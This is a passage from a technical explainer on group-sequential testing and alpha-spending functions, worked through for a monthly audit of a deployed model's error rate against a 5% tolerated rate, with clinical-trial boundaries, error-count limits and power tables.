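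Adding the levels gives the exact overall false-alarm rate only if no two looks can raise a false alarm in the same series, which Bax and colleagues describe as the worst case. Looks at a growing sample are far from that case, because a high error count in June makes a high count in December more likely. Lew and colleagues acknowledge later in their article that adding the levels ignores this correlation.

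The sum is still useful as an upper limit, since the true rate can never be higher. An auditor who knows nothing about how the tests are related can divide alpha by the number of looks, which guarantees an overall false-alarm rate no higher than alpha. With many looks, this correction is stricter than necessary, and the sum soon becomes meaningless as an estimate. For twenty looks at 5%, the sum is 100%, but the actual false-alarm rate is 25%.

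### Why an endless series always raises a false alarm

As the last row of the table illustrates, a model never becomes safe from false alarms, however long the audit continues. The estimated error rate settles closer to the true rate, but the alarm limit moves closer to the tolerated rate at the same pace. At a fixed z of 1.96, the alarm goes off when the estimated error rate reaches 9.3% after 100 outputs, 6.2% after 1,200 and 5.4% after 10,000.

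If an auditor looks only when the sample has grown a hundredfold since the last look, the old data make up 1% of the total, and the correlation between the results of successive looks is only 0.1. Each look is then almost an independent test with a 2.5% chance of a false alarm. If the looks continue forever, the chance of never raising a false alarm falls to zero, as it does for separate monthly audits. Looking more often can only increase the risk.

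Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, drew the same conclusion from the law of the iterated logarithm. It implies that, when the null hypothesis is exactly true, the z statistic repeatedly reaches values close to √(2 ln ln n), where n is the sample size and ln is the natural logarithm. This value grows without limit as n increases, so z will eventually cross any fixed threshold. Robbins described an unscrupulous experimenter who keeps sampling until the result is significant and then presents it to a statistician. He added that this can happen without anyone cheating, because the experimenter and the statistician are often the same person.

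However, the height grows extremely slowly. It passes 1.96 at about 900 outputs but doesn't reach 3 until about 10³⁹. Science 2.0 quotes the statistician I. J. Good, who for this reason thought the objection was more theoretical than practical. He estimated that an experimenter who wanted to be reasonably sure of reaching three standard errors would have to sample for billions of years.

Good's point holds for a limit of three standard errors, but an auditor who uses 1.96 has a practical problem long before a false alarm becomes certain. A dashboard that tests the accumulated results every working day makes 1,000 looks in about four years, by which time the chance of a false alarm is 53%, as the table shows. Robbins suggested fixing the sample size or, where that was too rigid, setting a minimum and maximum size between which the experiment could stop. His bound on the error depends on the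 ratio between the two sizes. An audit that may stop between 600 and 1,200 outputs therefore has a much lower risk of a false alarm than one that may stop between 100 and 10,000.

Some statisticians think the number of looks shouldn't matter. Under methods based on the likelihood, which measures how well each possible error rate explains the data, 75 errors in 1,200 outputs are the same evidence whether the auditor looked once or twelve times. This disagreement is about how to interpret the data, and it doesn't change the figures in the table. An organisation that has promised a supplier a false-alarm rate of 2.5% will break that promise if it looks every month with an uncorrected limit.

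### When looking is free

In the two-look example, all the extra false alarms came from years when the June total was over its limit and the December total was not. If later data can never reverse an early alarm, there are no such years, and the early look adds nothing to the false-alarm rate.

The Mayo Clinic plan that Seheult and colleagues describe meets this condition, because a second wrong result among the 84 cases decides the half-year's verdict. Statisticians call stopping at that point *curtailed inspection*.

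If 23 of the laboratory's 444 negative results were wrong, just enough to break its standard, reviewers would find the second error at about the 37th case on average. They would reach that case in the third month, so the laboratory could learn of a failure months before the end of the cycle.

Curtailment saves much less when a model is good. With no wrong results after 83 cases, the laboratory could skip only the last one. In the running example, a model with a 10% error rate would reach its 75th error around the middle of August, and one with a 7% rate would typically do so in November. A pass for a model with a 5% rate would not be certain until the last 16 or so outputs of the year. The simple proportion of errors in a curtailed sample tends to overstate the model's error rate, because the sample always ends on an error.

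Factory inspectors have long used plans that stop earlier than this. Robbins describes the double sampling method of Dodge and Romig, in which an inspector accepts a batch if the first sample has few defects, rejects it if there are many, and draws a second sample if the number is in between. A batch rejected after the first sample might have been accepted on the combined sample, so early rejection affects the error rates, and the designer has to calculate them for both stages together.

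A rule based on the running error rate behaves very differently from one based on a count, because the rate can fall after it rises. Suppose the Mayo laboratory investigated whenever more than 5% of the cases so far were wrong. One wrong result in the first month's 14 cases is 7.1%, so it would trigger an investigation, even though the plan allows one in the full 84. With only four wrong results among the 444, well within the standard, this would happen in the first month about 12% of the time. The laboratory's first half-year cycle passed with one wrong result. If that result had been among the first 14 cases, a one-in-six chance, the running-rate rule would have triggered an investigation.

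By the sixth month the same rule would be too lenient. Four wrong results in 84 cases is 4.8%, which is below the limit, but the laboratory's plan calls for an investigation after two. A fixed percentage limit doesn't account for the rate varying more in small samples than in large ones.

In the running example, the tolerated error rate is 5%. If the organisation raised the alarm in any month when the running error rate went above 5%, a model with a true error rate of exactly 5% would set it off in January 38% of the time, and at some point in the year about 78% of the time.

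Reading the results also doesn't raise the false-alarm rate if nobody can act on them. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* explains that the error rate rises when someone stops a trial because an interim result is significant and continues it otherwise. An auditor who plots the error count every month but gives a verdict only in December still has the false-alarm rate of a single test.

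That is hard to ensure in practice. Pocock reports a survey of cancer trials in which 34 of 40 had set the number of patients in advance, yet 33 had already analysed interim results. Of the 38 that answered a question about stopping early, 22 had no rule for it. Pocock also warned that seeing interim results could change how investigators behaved, and recommended some secrecy. In an audit, a team that sees poor results in spring might adjust the model, replace a reviewer or ask for extra labels. Any of these would be acting on a look, even if the formal verdict still came in December. To keep the monthly figures harmless, the organisation could give them only to people who have no say over the model or the audit.

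Suppose an organisation finds 50 errors in 500 outputs by the end of May. That error rate of 10% is about five standard errors above the tolerated rate, but curtailed inspection would make the organisation wait for the 75th error, and a rule against acting early would make it wait until December. To act in May and still keep its promised false-alarm rate, it would need to set a limit for May before the audit begins.

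## Fixed stopping boundaries for a planned series of looks

A limit for May uses part of the year's false-alarm allowance, so the other months need stricter limits too. A *boundary* is the value the test statistic must reach at a given look for the audit to stop and raise the alarm. A *group-sequential test* has a limited number of looks, with boundaries that together keep the false-alarm rate at alpha. Clinical trial statisticians published three well-known sets of boundaries in the 1970s. With monthly looks, their limits for May are 38, 40 and 41 errors, so an audit with 50 errors by then would have stopped under any of them.

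### One condition and many solutions

Suppose there are K looks, and the audit stops at look k if the z statistic Z(k) reaches the boundary bₖ. When the true error rate is exactly 5%, the boundaries must satisfy:

P(Z(1) ≥ b₁ or Z(2) ≥ b₂ or … or Z(K) ≥ b_K) = α

The correlations between the looks are enough to calculate this probability. Lecture notes from LTCC, a London centre for graduate mathematics, reduce the calculation to a chain of single integrals, one for each look. A computer can then adjust the boundaries until the total probability equals alpha.

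As Zhang, in *Early Stopping of Clinical Trials*, points out, many sets of boundaries meet the condition. The designer first has to choose a shape, such as one from the family that Wang and Tsiatis proposed in 1987:

bₖ = c × (k/K)^(Δ − ½)

Δ sets the shape of the boundary, which leaves only the constant c to find. Setting Δ = ½ gives Pocock's rule, where the boundary is the same at every look, and Δ = 0 gives the O'Brien–Fleming rule, where it starts very high and falls. Free software can calculate c, including the R package described in r-universe's *gsDesign* (2026).

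### The three rules in error counts

Stuart Pocock's rule, set out in *Group sequential methods in the design and analysis of clinical trials* (1977), raises the critical value by the same amount at every look. For a one-sided alpha of 2.5%, a table in the University of Washington's *Lecture 4* (2023) gives critical values of 2.178 for two looks, 2.413 for five and 2.555 for ten. The table stops at ten looks, but the same calculation gives 2.588 for twelve.

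The auditor converts this to a number of errors by multiplying it by the standard deviation of the error count, which after k months is √(100k × 0.05 × 0.95), or 2.18√k. Pocock's rule therefore raises the alarm when the total is 5.64√k errors above the expected 5k.

Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published their rule in 1979, in *A Multiple Testing Procedure for Clinical Trials*. The boundary is:

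bₖ = c × √(K/k)

The constant c is the boundary at the last look. It is 2.087 for ten looks and about 2.097 for twelve, so the boundary falls from 7.26 in January to 2.097 in December. The rule is simpler in error counts, because the boundary shrinks as 1/√k while the standard deviation grows as √k, and the two cancel. The alarm goes off in any month when the total is 2.097 × √12 × 2.18, or 15.8, errors above expectation, which in practice means 16.

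The third rule comes from John Haybittle's 1971 article on cancer trials and from Peto, Pike and colleagues (1976), in *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation*. Peto and colleagues suggested stopping early only if the chi-square statistic reached an extreme value such as 9, which corresponds to a z of 3. Otherwise the trial would run to its planned end and receive an ordinary analysis. They thought the final p-value would usually need no correction for the early looks. In the running example, the boundary is a z of 3 from January to November and 1.96 in December.

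| End of month | Expected errors at a 5% rate | Pocock limit | Haybittle–Peto limit | O'Brien–Fleming limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 5 | 11 | 12 | 21 |
| February | 10 | 18 | 20 | 26 |
| March | 15 | 25 | 27 | 31 |
| May | 25 | 38 | 40 | 41 |
| June | 30 | 44 | 47 | 46 |
| September | 45 | 62 | 65 | 61 |
| November | 55 | 74 | 77 | 71 |
| December | 60 | 80 | 75 | 76 |

An auditor who looks only once, in December, fails the model at 75 errors. With earlier looks, the December limit rises to 76 under O'Brien–Fleming and 80 under Pocock. A model that ends the year with 77 errors therefore passes under Pocock's rule, although it would have failed if December had been the only look. The University of Washington notes that Pocock himself recommends against his rule because its final boundary is too high.

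Haybittle–Peto keeps the ordinary December limit, so with twelve looks its false-alarm rate is about 2.9% instead of 2.5%. The University of Washington gives a stricter version, which stops early only if the one-sided p-value is 0.001 or less and subtracts 0.001 from the final alpha for each early look. With eleven early looks, the final test has an alpha of 1.4% and a limit of 77 errors. This version guarantees the overall rate however the looks are spaced, but it is stricter than necessary because it assumes that false alarms at different looks never overlap. A direct calculation shows that, with a boundary of 3 at the early looks, a final z of about 2.03 would be enough to hold the overall rate to 2.5%.

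The sudden drop at the end of the Haybittle–Peto boundary can also cause a model to fail after a month without errors. Suppose a model has made 76 errors by the end of November, one short of the limit, so the audit continues. If it makes no errors in December, its total is still 76, but that is now over the limit, so it fails. This can't happen under O'Brien–Fleming. A model below the limit in November needs at least six errors in December to reach the next limit, which is more than the tolerated rate would produce on average. The University of Washington describes O'Brien–Fleming as the steepest falling boundary that avoids this inconsistency.

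### Where the normal approximation fails

All of these limits use a normal approximation for the error count. Pocock's 1977 paper derived exact results for normal data and showed by simulation that they could be adapted to other kinds of data. But an auditor who expects five errors in January has very little data. The count can't fall below zero but can rise well above ten, so large totals are more common than the normal curve implies.

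Pocock's boundary of 2.588 should give a false alarm at a single look 0.5% of the time, but the exact binomial probability of 11 or more errors in 100 outputs is 1.1% when the true rate is 5%. The February and March limits are also too low. The chance of a false alarm reaches 2.4% by the end of March, nearly the allowance for the whole year, and exceeds 4% by December.

The original Haybittle–Peto limits have an exact rate of nearly 4% over the year. O'Brien–Fleming has a lower rate, 3.3%, because its limits are so strict in the early months. Its normal approximation for January is wrong by a factor of about 100,000, but the exact chance of 21 errors is still only about two in a hundred million. Most of the excess in O'Brien–Fleming's rate comes from the last few months, when the approximation is only slightly wrong.

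One remedy is to apply the boundary to an exact p-value instead of to z. The University of Washington recommends this for small samples and gives the example of a t-test with five patients in each group. An auditor can do the same with the binomial distribution. Pocock's nominal p-value for twelve looks is 0.0048, and the smallest January error count with an exact p-value below that is 12, at 0.0043. For a z of 3, the nominal p-value is 0.00135, which moves the January limit from 12 errors to 14.

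This makes each look safe on its own terms, but it doesn't give the false-alarm rate for the whole series. A short program or a spreadsheet can calculate that rate exactly:

1. List the probability of every possible January total when the true error rate is 5%.
2. Remove the totals that reach the January limit and record their combined probability.
3. Add 100 more outputs to each remaining total, using the binomial distribution, to get the probabilities for February.
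4. Repeat to the end of the year and add up the recorded probabilities.

For O'Brien–Fleming, this calculation shows that raising the margin from 16 to 17 errors above expectation lowers the rate to 2.4%. The organisation should use 17 if it has promised to stay below 2.5%.

Another option is to start looking later. Peto and colleagues advised against even a brief inspection of a trial's results until dozens of deaths had occurred, because very small samples are the most likely to mislead. At five expected errors a month, a model at its limit takes about five months to produce two dozen. Waiting that long would remove most of the problem with the approximation, but it would leave a badly broken model in use until May.

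### How soon each rule detects a failure

The rules differ most when the failure is large. If the true error rate jumps to 15% on 1 January, the chance of detecting it by the end of January is 90% with Pocock's limit of 11 errors, 84% with Haybittle–Peto's limit of 12, and only 7% with O'Brien–Fleming's limit of 21. With O'Brien–Fleming, the chance rises to 81% by the end of February and 99% by the end of March, so detection is usually delayed by a month.

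A rise to 7% takes much longer to detect. The next table gives the approximate chance that each rule has raised the alarm by the end of a given month. Under the normal approximation used for the table, the false-alarm rate is 2.5% for Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming and 2.9% for Haybittle–Peto.

| Alarm by the end of | Pocock | Haybittle–Peto | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 25% | 14% | 1% |
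| June | 47% | 32% | 28% |
| September | 64% | 49% | 64% |
| December | 75% | 86% | 84% |

Pocock's rule has higher cumulative power in the first half of the year, but O'Brien–Fleming matches it by September and ends the year nine percentage points higher. Haybittle–Peto detects many of these failures only in December, when its boundary drops. A single December look has 85% power, so an organisation that uses O'Brien–Fleming loses about one percentage point of power and gains eleven extra chances to stop early.

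When the evidence is strong enough, the choice of rule makes no difference. In one trial described by the University of Washington, doctors tested whether the drug AZT prevents mothers from passing HIV to their babies. They planned to include 636 mother-infant pairs. After 363 births, 40 infants in the placebo group and 13 in the AZT group had HIV, which gave a z of 4.03. All three rules would have stopped the trial at that point.

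Most trial statisticians came to favour strict early boundaries, such as O'Brien–Fleming and Haybittle–Peto, only in the late 1990s or early 2000s, according to the James Lind Library. Zhang gives several reasons for this preference, including that early data are less reliable and may be unrepresentative. This applies to audits as well, because reviewers who are still learning the labelling rules in January will probably make more mistakes then than in June.

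Another of Zhang's reasons is that most trials have found no significant difference, so a rule that is cheap when nothing is wrong saves money overall. Whether this applies to audits depends on how often deployed models fail. An early alarm is also worth more in an audit if the model is harming people until the fault is found. O'Brien–Fleming is the better choice for the running example, because the organisation wants to detect a rise to 7% and Pocock's rule would miss it in one year out of four. An organisation mainly worried about sudden, large failures could reasonably prefer Haybittle–Peto, with exact limits for the first few months.

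### The price of looking

To get back the power lost to extra looks, the organisation has to plan a larger sample. The ratio between the new maximum and the sample for a single look is the *inflation factor*. Zhang's figures for a two-sided alpha of 5% and 90% power show how it grows:

| Number of looks | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 1.15 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 1.18 | 1.02 |
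| 5 | 1.21 | 1.03 |
| 7 | 1.24 | 1.03 |

With ten looks and 80% power, O'Brien–Fleming boundaries multiply the maximum sample needed for a single look by only 1.04, according to LTCC. In an example in *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, Pocock boundaries raise the maximum sample from 168 for a single look to 220 for ten, an increase of 31%.

For twelve looks and 85% power, the factors are about 1.30 for Pocock's rule and 1.04 for O'Brien–Fleming. The organisation in the running example would therefore need roughly 1,560 labels a year (130 a month) under Pocock's rule and about 1,250 (104 a month) under O'Brien–Fleming. It would need nearly 1,400 a year under the stricter version of Haybittle–Peto, which has a final alpha of 1.4%.

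These are maximums, and an audit that stops early uses fewer labels. If the organisation keeps its plan of 1,200 labels and the true rate is 7%, the audit will stop after about 840 labels on average under O'Brien–Fleming. Under Pocock's rule the average is about 720, but the test has lower power.

Zhang compares the two rules at equal power, with five looks and a real difference of the size the test was designed to detect. On average, Pocock's rule uses 68% of the single-look sample and O'Brien–Fleming uses 75%. If there is no difference, the test seldom stops early, so the average is close to the maximum, which is 121% for Pocock and 103% for O'Brien–Fleming. Compared with O'Brien–Fleming, Pocock's rule therefore saves about 7% of the single-look sample when a model has failed, but needs about 18% more when it hasn't. An organisation would save labels with Pocock's rule only if more than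 about seven in ten of the models it audited had failed, which is unlikely for models in use.

The organisation could look every quarter instead of every month. With four looks, the O'Brien–Fleming boundary in December is 2.024, which is 15.3 errors above expectation. This rounds up to 16, the same margin as in the monthly plan, so the limits for March, June, September and December are also the same. The monthly plan's eight extra looks raise the exact false-alarm rate from about 2.7% to 3.3%, but they reduce the average number of labels needed to detect a 7% error rate from about 910 to 840.

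That saving is modest for a slow decline but greater for a sudden one, since quarterly looks could not catch a failure that begins in April until the end of June. Monthly looks are therefore worth having under O'Brien–Fleming if the analysis takes little work. They are harder to justify under Pocock's rule, because four looks need about 18% more labels than one, and twelve need about 30% more than one.

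The calculations for both rules assume that the looks are equally spaced and that the organisation fixes their number in advance, so an audit needs a more flexible method if labels arrive late one month. As with curtailed inspection, an audit that stops at a boundary tends to overstate the model's error rate.

### Stopping early because the model is acceptable

So far, the only reason to stop early has been that the model looks bad. An organisation may also want to stop labelling when the results are so good that an alarm by December is very unlikely. Trial statisticians call the corresponding limit a *futility boundary*. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (Sokolova and Sokolov, 2026) defines futility as stopping because a treatment is unlikely to show a meaningful benefit even if the trial continues. In an audit, the equivalent decision means that the model is performing well, and the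 boundary is an *acceptance limit*.

Suppose the organisation uses O'Brien–Fleming with the exact margin of 17, and decides to pass the model in June if it has made 30 errors or fewer in 600 outputs. A model with a true error rate of 5% will pass in June about 55% of the time, and each pass saves 600 labels. A model with a 7% rate will pass about 3% of the time. Most of the 7% models that pass in June would not have triggered an alarm anyway, so the power falls by less than one percentage point.

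A more generous limit would reduce the audit's power more. If the organisation passed any model with 35 errors or fewer in June, it would finish about 85% of its audits of models with a 5% error rate that month. It would also pass about 15% of models with a 7% error rate, and the power of the whole audit would fall by about six percentage points.

Early acceptance can only reduce the false-alarm rate, because some of the models that pass in June would have crossed the alarm limit later by chance. With the acceptance limit of 35, the rate falls from 2.4% to about 2%. The designer can deal with this difference in two ways:

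- With a *binding* acceptance limit, the designer assumes that the audit will always stop when it reaches the limit. This frees some of the false-alarm allowance, which the designer can use to lower the alarm limits and recover a little power.
- With a *non-binding* limit, the designer calculates the alarm limits as if early acceptance did not exist. The organisation can then continue after reaching the acceptance limit without breaking its promised false-alarm rate.

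A binding limit is risky because people don't always follow it. If the model passes in June but a manager asks the reviewers to continue until December, the lower alarm limits will produce more false alarms than the organisation promised. Non-binding limits are the default in the statistical software Stata, according to Stata's *gsbounds*, and they suit most audits. With the acceptance limit of 30, a binding rule would free less than a tenth of a percentage point of the false-alarm rate, too little to lower even one month's alarm limit noticeably. The organisation also has good reason to continue some reviews after a pass in June, because the first 600 outputs can't reveal a fault that appears in July.

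## Alpha spending for uneven months and late labels

The limits in a group-sequential plan depend on a timetable, and audits often fall behind schedule. Suppose the organisation in the running example plans three looks, in June, September and December. Two reviewers are ill in March and the month yields 60 labels instead of 100, so the June look has 560 instead of 600. Then nobody has time for the September analysis, or a regulator asks for an extra one in October. Fixed boundaries do not allow for such changes, as Penn State's statistics course page *Alpha Spending Function approach* points out.

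This problem first arose in clinical trials. The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial compared the drug propranolol with a placebo in 3,837 patients, and its monitoring board planned seven looks with O'Brien–Fleming boundaries. The board stopped the trial after the sixth look, when the test statistic reached 2.82 against a boundary of 2.23. According to *Interim Analysis*, critics then pointed out that the board had met by the calendar, so the number of deaths between looks varied. Simulations suggested that this usually mattered little for O'Brien–Fleming boundaries. But the critics also asked what the board would have done if it had wanted an additional meeting, which the method made no provision for.

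### A budget for false alarms

Lan and DeMets (1983), in *Discrete Sequential Boundaries for Clinical Trials*, proposed fixing the rate at which the test uses up alpha and leaving the dates open. Their *alpha-spending function*, α\*(t), gives the total false-alarm probability that the audit may have used by the time it holds a share t of its planned information. This share is the *information fraction*, which for an audit is normally the number of labels in hand divided by the planned total. The function starts at zero, never falls, and reaches alpha when t is 1. At each look k, the boundaries have to satisfy:

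P(Z(1) ≥ b₁ or … or Z(k) ≥ bₖ) = α\*(tₖ)

The equation for look k involves only the looks so far, so an auditor can calculate June's boundary without knowing how many more looks will follow.

Three kinds of function cover most uses:

- **O'Brien–Fleming type:** α\*(t) = 2 − 2Φ(z₁₋α/₂ / √t)
- **Pocock type:** α\*(t) = α ln(1 + (e − 1)t)
- **Power family:** α\*(t) = αt^θ, where θ is a positive number

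Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With a one-sided alpha of 2.5%, the z in the first formula is 2.24. The table shows how much of the 2.5% each function has spent at four points in the year. The Pocock-type figures match those in *Spending functions*, a chapter of the gsDesign software manual.

| Share of planned labels in hand | O'Brien–Fleming type | Pocock type | Power, θ = 1 | Power, θ = 3 |
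|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | under 0.001% | 0.89% | 0.63% | 0.04% |
| 50% | 0.15% | 1.55% | 1.25% | 0.31% |
| 75% | 0.97% | 2.07% | 1.88% | 1.05% |
| 100% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

With equally spaced looks, the first two functions nearly reproduce the boundaries they imitate. For five looks, Lan and DeMets calculated:

| Boundary, one-sided alpha 2.5% | Look 1 | Look 2 | Look 3 | Look 4 | Look 5 |
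|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien–Fleming, original | 4.56 | 3.23 | 2.63 | 2.28 | 2.04 |
| O'Brien–Fleming type | 4.90 | 3.35 | 2.68 | 2.29 | 2.03 |
| Pocock, original | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.41 |
| Pocock type | 2.44 | 2.43 | 2.41 | 2.40 | 2.39 |
| Power, θ = 1 | 2.58 | 2.49 | 2.41 | 2.34 | 2.28 |

The organisation has to choose the function before it sees any data. *Exhausting the type I error level in event-driven group-sequential designs* (2025) reports from experience that the O'Brien–Fleming type is the most common choice for trials with a single endpoint.

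A different aim can lead to a very different spending function. *A General Framework for Optimal Group Sequential Testing via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2026) uses a computer search to find the boundaries that minimise the expected sample size. In its simulation with three looks, the best solution spends 0.0449 of an alpha of 0.05 at the first look. That suits someone who expects a real effect and wants to finish quickly, but auditors are seldom in that position.

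### Three uneven looks, step by step

For the running example, the organisation chooses the O'Brien–Fleming type. The reviewers are still 40 labels behind in September but catch up by December, so the three looks have 560, 860 and 1,200 labels. The steps are the same each time:

1. Divide the labels in hand by 1,200 to get the information fraction.
2. Find the total alpha released by that point, and subtract what the earlier looks have spent.
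3. Find the boundary for which the chance of crossing now, without having crossed before, equals the remainder.

In June, the information fraction is 560/1,200, or 0.467. Dividing 2.24 by √0.467 gives 3.28, which a standard normal variable exceeds with a probability of 0.052%. The formula doubles that to 0.103%. There are no earlier looks, so the boundary is the z-value with a 0.103% chance of a false alarm, which is 3.08. At a 5% error rate, the expected count is 28 errors and the standard deviation is 5.16, so the limit is 15.9 errors above expectation, or 44 in total.

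By September, the fraction is 0.717 and the function allows a total false-alarm probability of 0.811%. June used 0.103%, which leaves 0.707%. The June and September results share 560 outputs, so their correlation is √(560/860), or 0.81. A boundary of 2.42 would be crossed in September with probability 0.78%. About 0.07 percentage points of that covers cases in which the audit would already have stopped in June, so the chance of a new false alarm is the required 0.71%. The limit is 59 errors.

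In December, the full 2.5% is available and 1.69 points of it are unspent. At a boundary of 2.01, the chance of a crossing is 2.25%. Of that, 0.56 points come from years that had already crossed in June or September, so new crossings use the remaining 1.69 points. The limit is 76 errors.

| Look | Labels | Alpha released so far | Newly spent | Boundary (z) | p-value needed | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
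| June | 560 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 3.08 | 0.10% | 44 |
| September | 860 | 0.81% | 0.71% | 2.42 | 0.78% | 59 |
| December | 1,200 | 2.50% | 1.69% | 2.01 | 2.25% | 76 |

If the organisation misses the September look, that period's alpha stays in the budget. All the alpha released since June is then available for the December look, and the December limit falls from 76 errors to 75. If a regulator asks for an extra look in October, at 960 labels, the cumulative alpha under the spending function is 1.22% by then. That leaves 0.41% for the October look and correspondingly less for December.

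The University of Wisconsin's *Programs for Computing Group Sequential Boundaries Using the Lan-DeMets Method* can do the December calculation and handles unplanned and unequally spaced looks, as do several R packages. These programs use the normal approximation, so the auditor should check the limits with the exact binomial calculation for fixed boundaries, adding the actual number of labels at each step instead of 100.

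### A simpler rule with the same origin

All three limits in the example are 16 errors above expectation, rounded up, because of how Lan and DeMets derived the first function. They imagined someone who watches the results continuously and raises the alarm when the total is a fixed distance above expectation. The function is the probability that this person has raised a false alarm by time t. An auditor who looks only three times misses crossings that reverse before the next look, so each look can use the alpha that has built up since the last one.

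In the continuous version, when the model is exactly at its limit, a total that has just reached the line is equally likely to finish the year above or below it. The chance of ever touching the line is therefore twice the chance of finishing above it. For a 2.5% false-alarm rate, the line has to be 2.24 standard deviations of the year-end total above expectation, which is 16.9 errors above expectation with 1,200 labels.

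*YEAST* (Kurennoy, Dodin and colleagues, 2024) uses this boundary to monitor online experiments, and an auditor could use it too. The auditor would raise the alarm whenever the total reaches 17 errors above expectation. This rule needs no software and allows any number of looks at any time, provided the audit ends at 1,200 labels. Compared with the three-look plan, it raises the December limit by one error, which reduces the power to detect a 7% error rate by at most three percentage points. The guarantee again relies on the normal approximation, so an auditor who looks every day should check the exact false-alarm rate.

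The O'Brien–Fleming shape still makes it hard to stop in the first few months. Lan and DeMets suggested capping the boundary, for example at 3.5. In a five-look test with an alpha of 5%, this lowered the first boundary from 4.23 to 3.50 and raised the second only from 2.89 to 2.91, with no visible change to the rest. In the running example, a z of 3.5 corresponds to a false-alarm probability of 0.023%, which puts the January limit at 15 errors instead of 21 under exact binomial probabilities. A model whose error rate had jumped to 15% would trigger the alarm in January more than half the time, instead of 7%.

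### Two ways to misuse the budget

The first mistake is to use the newly spent alpha as the p-value threshold for a look. In the example, December has 1.69% to spend, but the correct threshold is 2.25%. A three-look design in *Sequential methods and trial protocols* has a similar gap: the last look spends 1.78% and has a threshold of 2.25%. The threshold is higher because some of the years that cross it in December already had a false alarm at an earlier look. An auditor who requires a p-value below 1.69% counts those years twice. The December limit then rises to 77 errors and the overall false-alarm rate falls to about 2.0%, which is safe but leaves a fifth of the allowance unused.

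The opposite mistake is to use the *total* released so far as the threshold. *Towards Regulatory-Confirmed Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2025), which applies machine learning to trial design, appears to do this. It describes comparing the p-value at each look with the value of an O'Brien–Fleming spending function, which reaches the full 5% at the end. In the running example, that would mean thresholds of 0.10%, 0.81% and 2.5%, and a false-alarm rate of about 2.7%. The excess is small because this function spends little early. It would be much larger with a Pocock-type function.

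A subtler misuse is to add a look because the last result was suggestive. The calculation is valid for any timetable that does not depend on the results. Suppose an artificial spending function releases half of the 2.5% alpha by the end of June, with 600 labels in hand, and the other half with the next label. June's boundary is 2.24. If z is between 1.96 and 2.24, the auditor checks one more output and looks again. With the rest of the alpha now available, the boundary has dropped to about 1.96, and the alarm goes off. If z is below 1.96, the auditor waits until December and spends the remaining 1.25% then. Either timetable has a false-alarm rate of 2.5% if it is fixed in advance, but choosing between them after seeing the June result raises the rate to about 3.5%.

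This trick has little effect with smooth functions. If the organisation adds a look in July, a month after the 560-label look, the O'Brien–Fleming type has released only another 0.15%. *Interim Analysis* cites work showing that even more than doubling the frequency of looks in response to a strong trend has very little effect on the false-alarm rate. Deliberate abuse of a spending function can at worst double the rate, but with the common functions even the most calculated attempts did no more harm than could reasonably happen by accident. An organisation that adds one look to a smooth plan because it is worried about patients loses the formal guarantee but little else, and it should record its reason.

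Changing the planned total is more dangerous. Suppose the September count is 58 errors, one short of the limit, and the organisation then announces that the audit will end at 900 labels. The 860 labels in hand become 96% of the total instead of 72%, and the function releases 2.2% instead of 0.8%. The limit drops from 59 errors to 56, so the model fails on the same data. The new limit would be legitimate if the organisation had cut the total because a reviewer had resigned, without seeing the results.

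### When the year ends with the wrong number of labels

If the reviewers never make up the 40 labels lost in March, the year ends with 1,160. The information fraction is then 0.967, and the spending function has released only 2.26% alpha, which gives a limit of 74 errors. Because December is the last look, the organisation can spend the full 2.5% then, which lowers the limit to 73. This is valid as long as the shortfall was unrelated to the results.

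Too many labels cause more trouble. If the organisation has already spent all its alpha at 1,200 labels, it has none left for another look. If it knows before December that the total will be higher, it can save the last of the alpha for the final look and calculate that boundary from the actual number of labels. It can't keep the old limits, because continuing to about 1,600 labels under the rule of 17 errors above expectation would raise the false-alarm rate from about 2.4% to about 5%.

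Kurennoy and colleagues saw the same effect in real data. They took customers' orders from an online shop, randomly assigned the customers to two groups 100,000 times, and counted how often each method found a difference that wasn't there. They had planned for 8,972 orders, but 12,068 arrived. Their own test gave false alarms 2.2% of the time when they stopped at the planned number and 4.4% when they continued to the end. It stayed within their 5% target only because it had started well below it. An O'Brien–Fleming-type spending test had a false-alarm rate of 2.7% over the full period.

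In that study, some customers placed many orders, and orders from one customer tend to resemble each other. When the team estimated the variance as if all orders were independent, the spending test's false-alarm rate rose from 2.7% to 13.3%. An audit sample can likewise contain several scans from one patient. If every patient in the running example contributed two outputs that were always right or wrong together, the standard deviation of the yearly error count would be 10.7 instead of 7.5. A single December look with a limit of 75 would then raise a false alarm in about 8% of years. No spending function corrects this, and the simplest remedy is to draw at most one output per patient.

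When the final number of labels is hard to predict, *Interim Analysis* offers two options. The auditor can estimate the total and update the estimate as labels arrive, or spend alpha according to the calendar and use the labels in hand only to calculate the correlations between looks. The second option suits an annual audit because the auditor always knows what fraction of the year has passed, such as five-twelfths at the end of May, even when the year's total number of labels is uncertain.

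### Use in model monitoring

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, apply a spending function to a deployed model that predicts which patients will return to hospital. Their test statistic is the largest of many running sums, so the usual normal formulas don't give its boundary, and they find it by simulation. At each step they generate many artificial histories in which the model is exactly as bad as the null hypothesis allows, and they set the alarm limit so that the share of histories that have crossed it by then matches the spending function. They analyse the data in batches of 50 and spend a total alpha of 10% evenly over 4,000 patients, so each of the 80 looks receives 0.125%.

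An auditor can do the same with error counts. In the running example with monthly looks, even spending allows an additional 0.21% chance of a false alarm each month. The auditor simulates 100,000 years at an error rate of exactly 5% and finds the lowest January limit that no more than 208 of them reach. About 430 years have 12 or more errors in January and about 150 have 13 or more, so the limit is 13. The auditor removes the years that reached it, adds February's simulated outputs to the rest, and repeats the process, carrying forward the roughly 60 false alarms left over from January. The simulation avoids the normal approximation and works for any statistic a computer can calculate.

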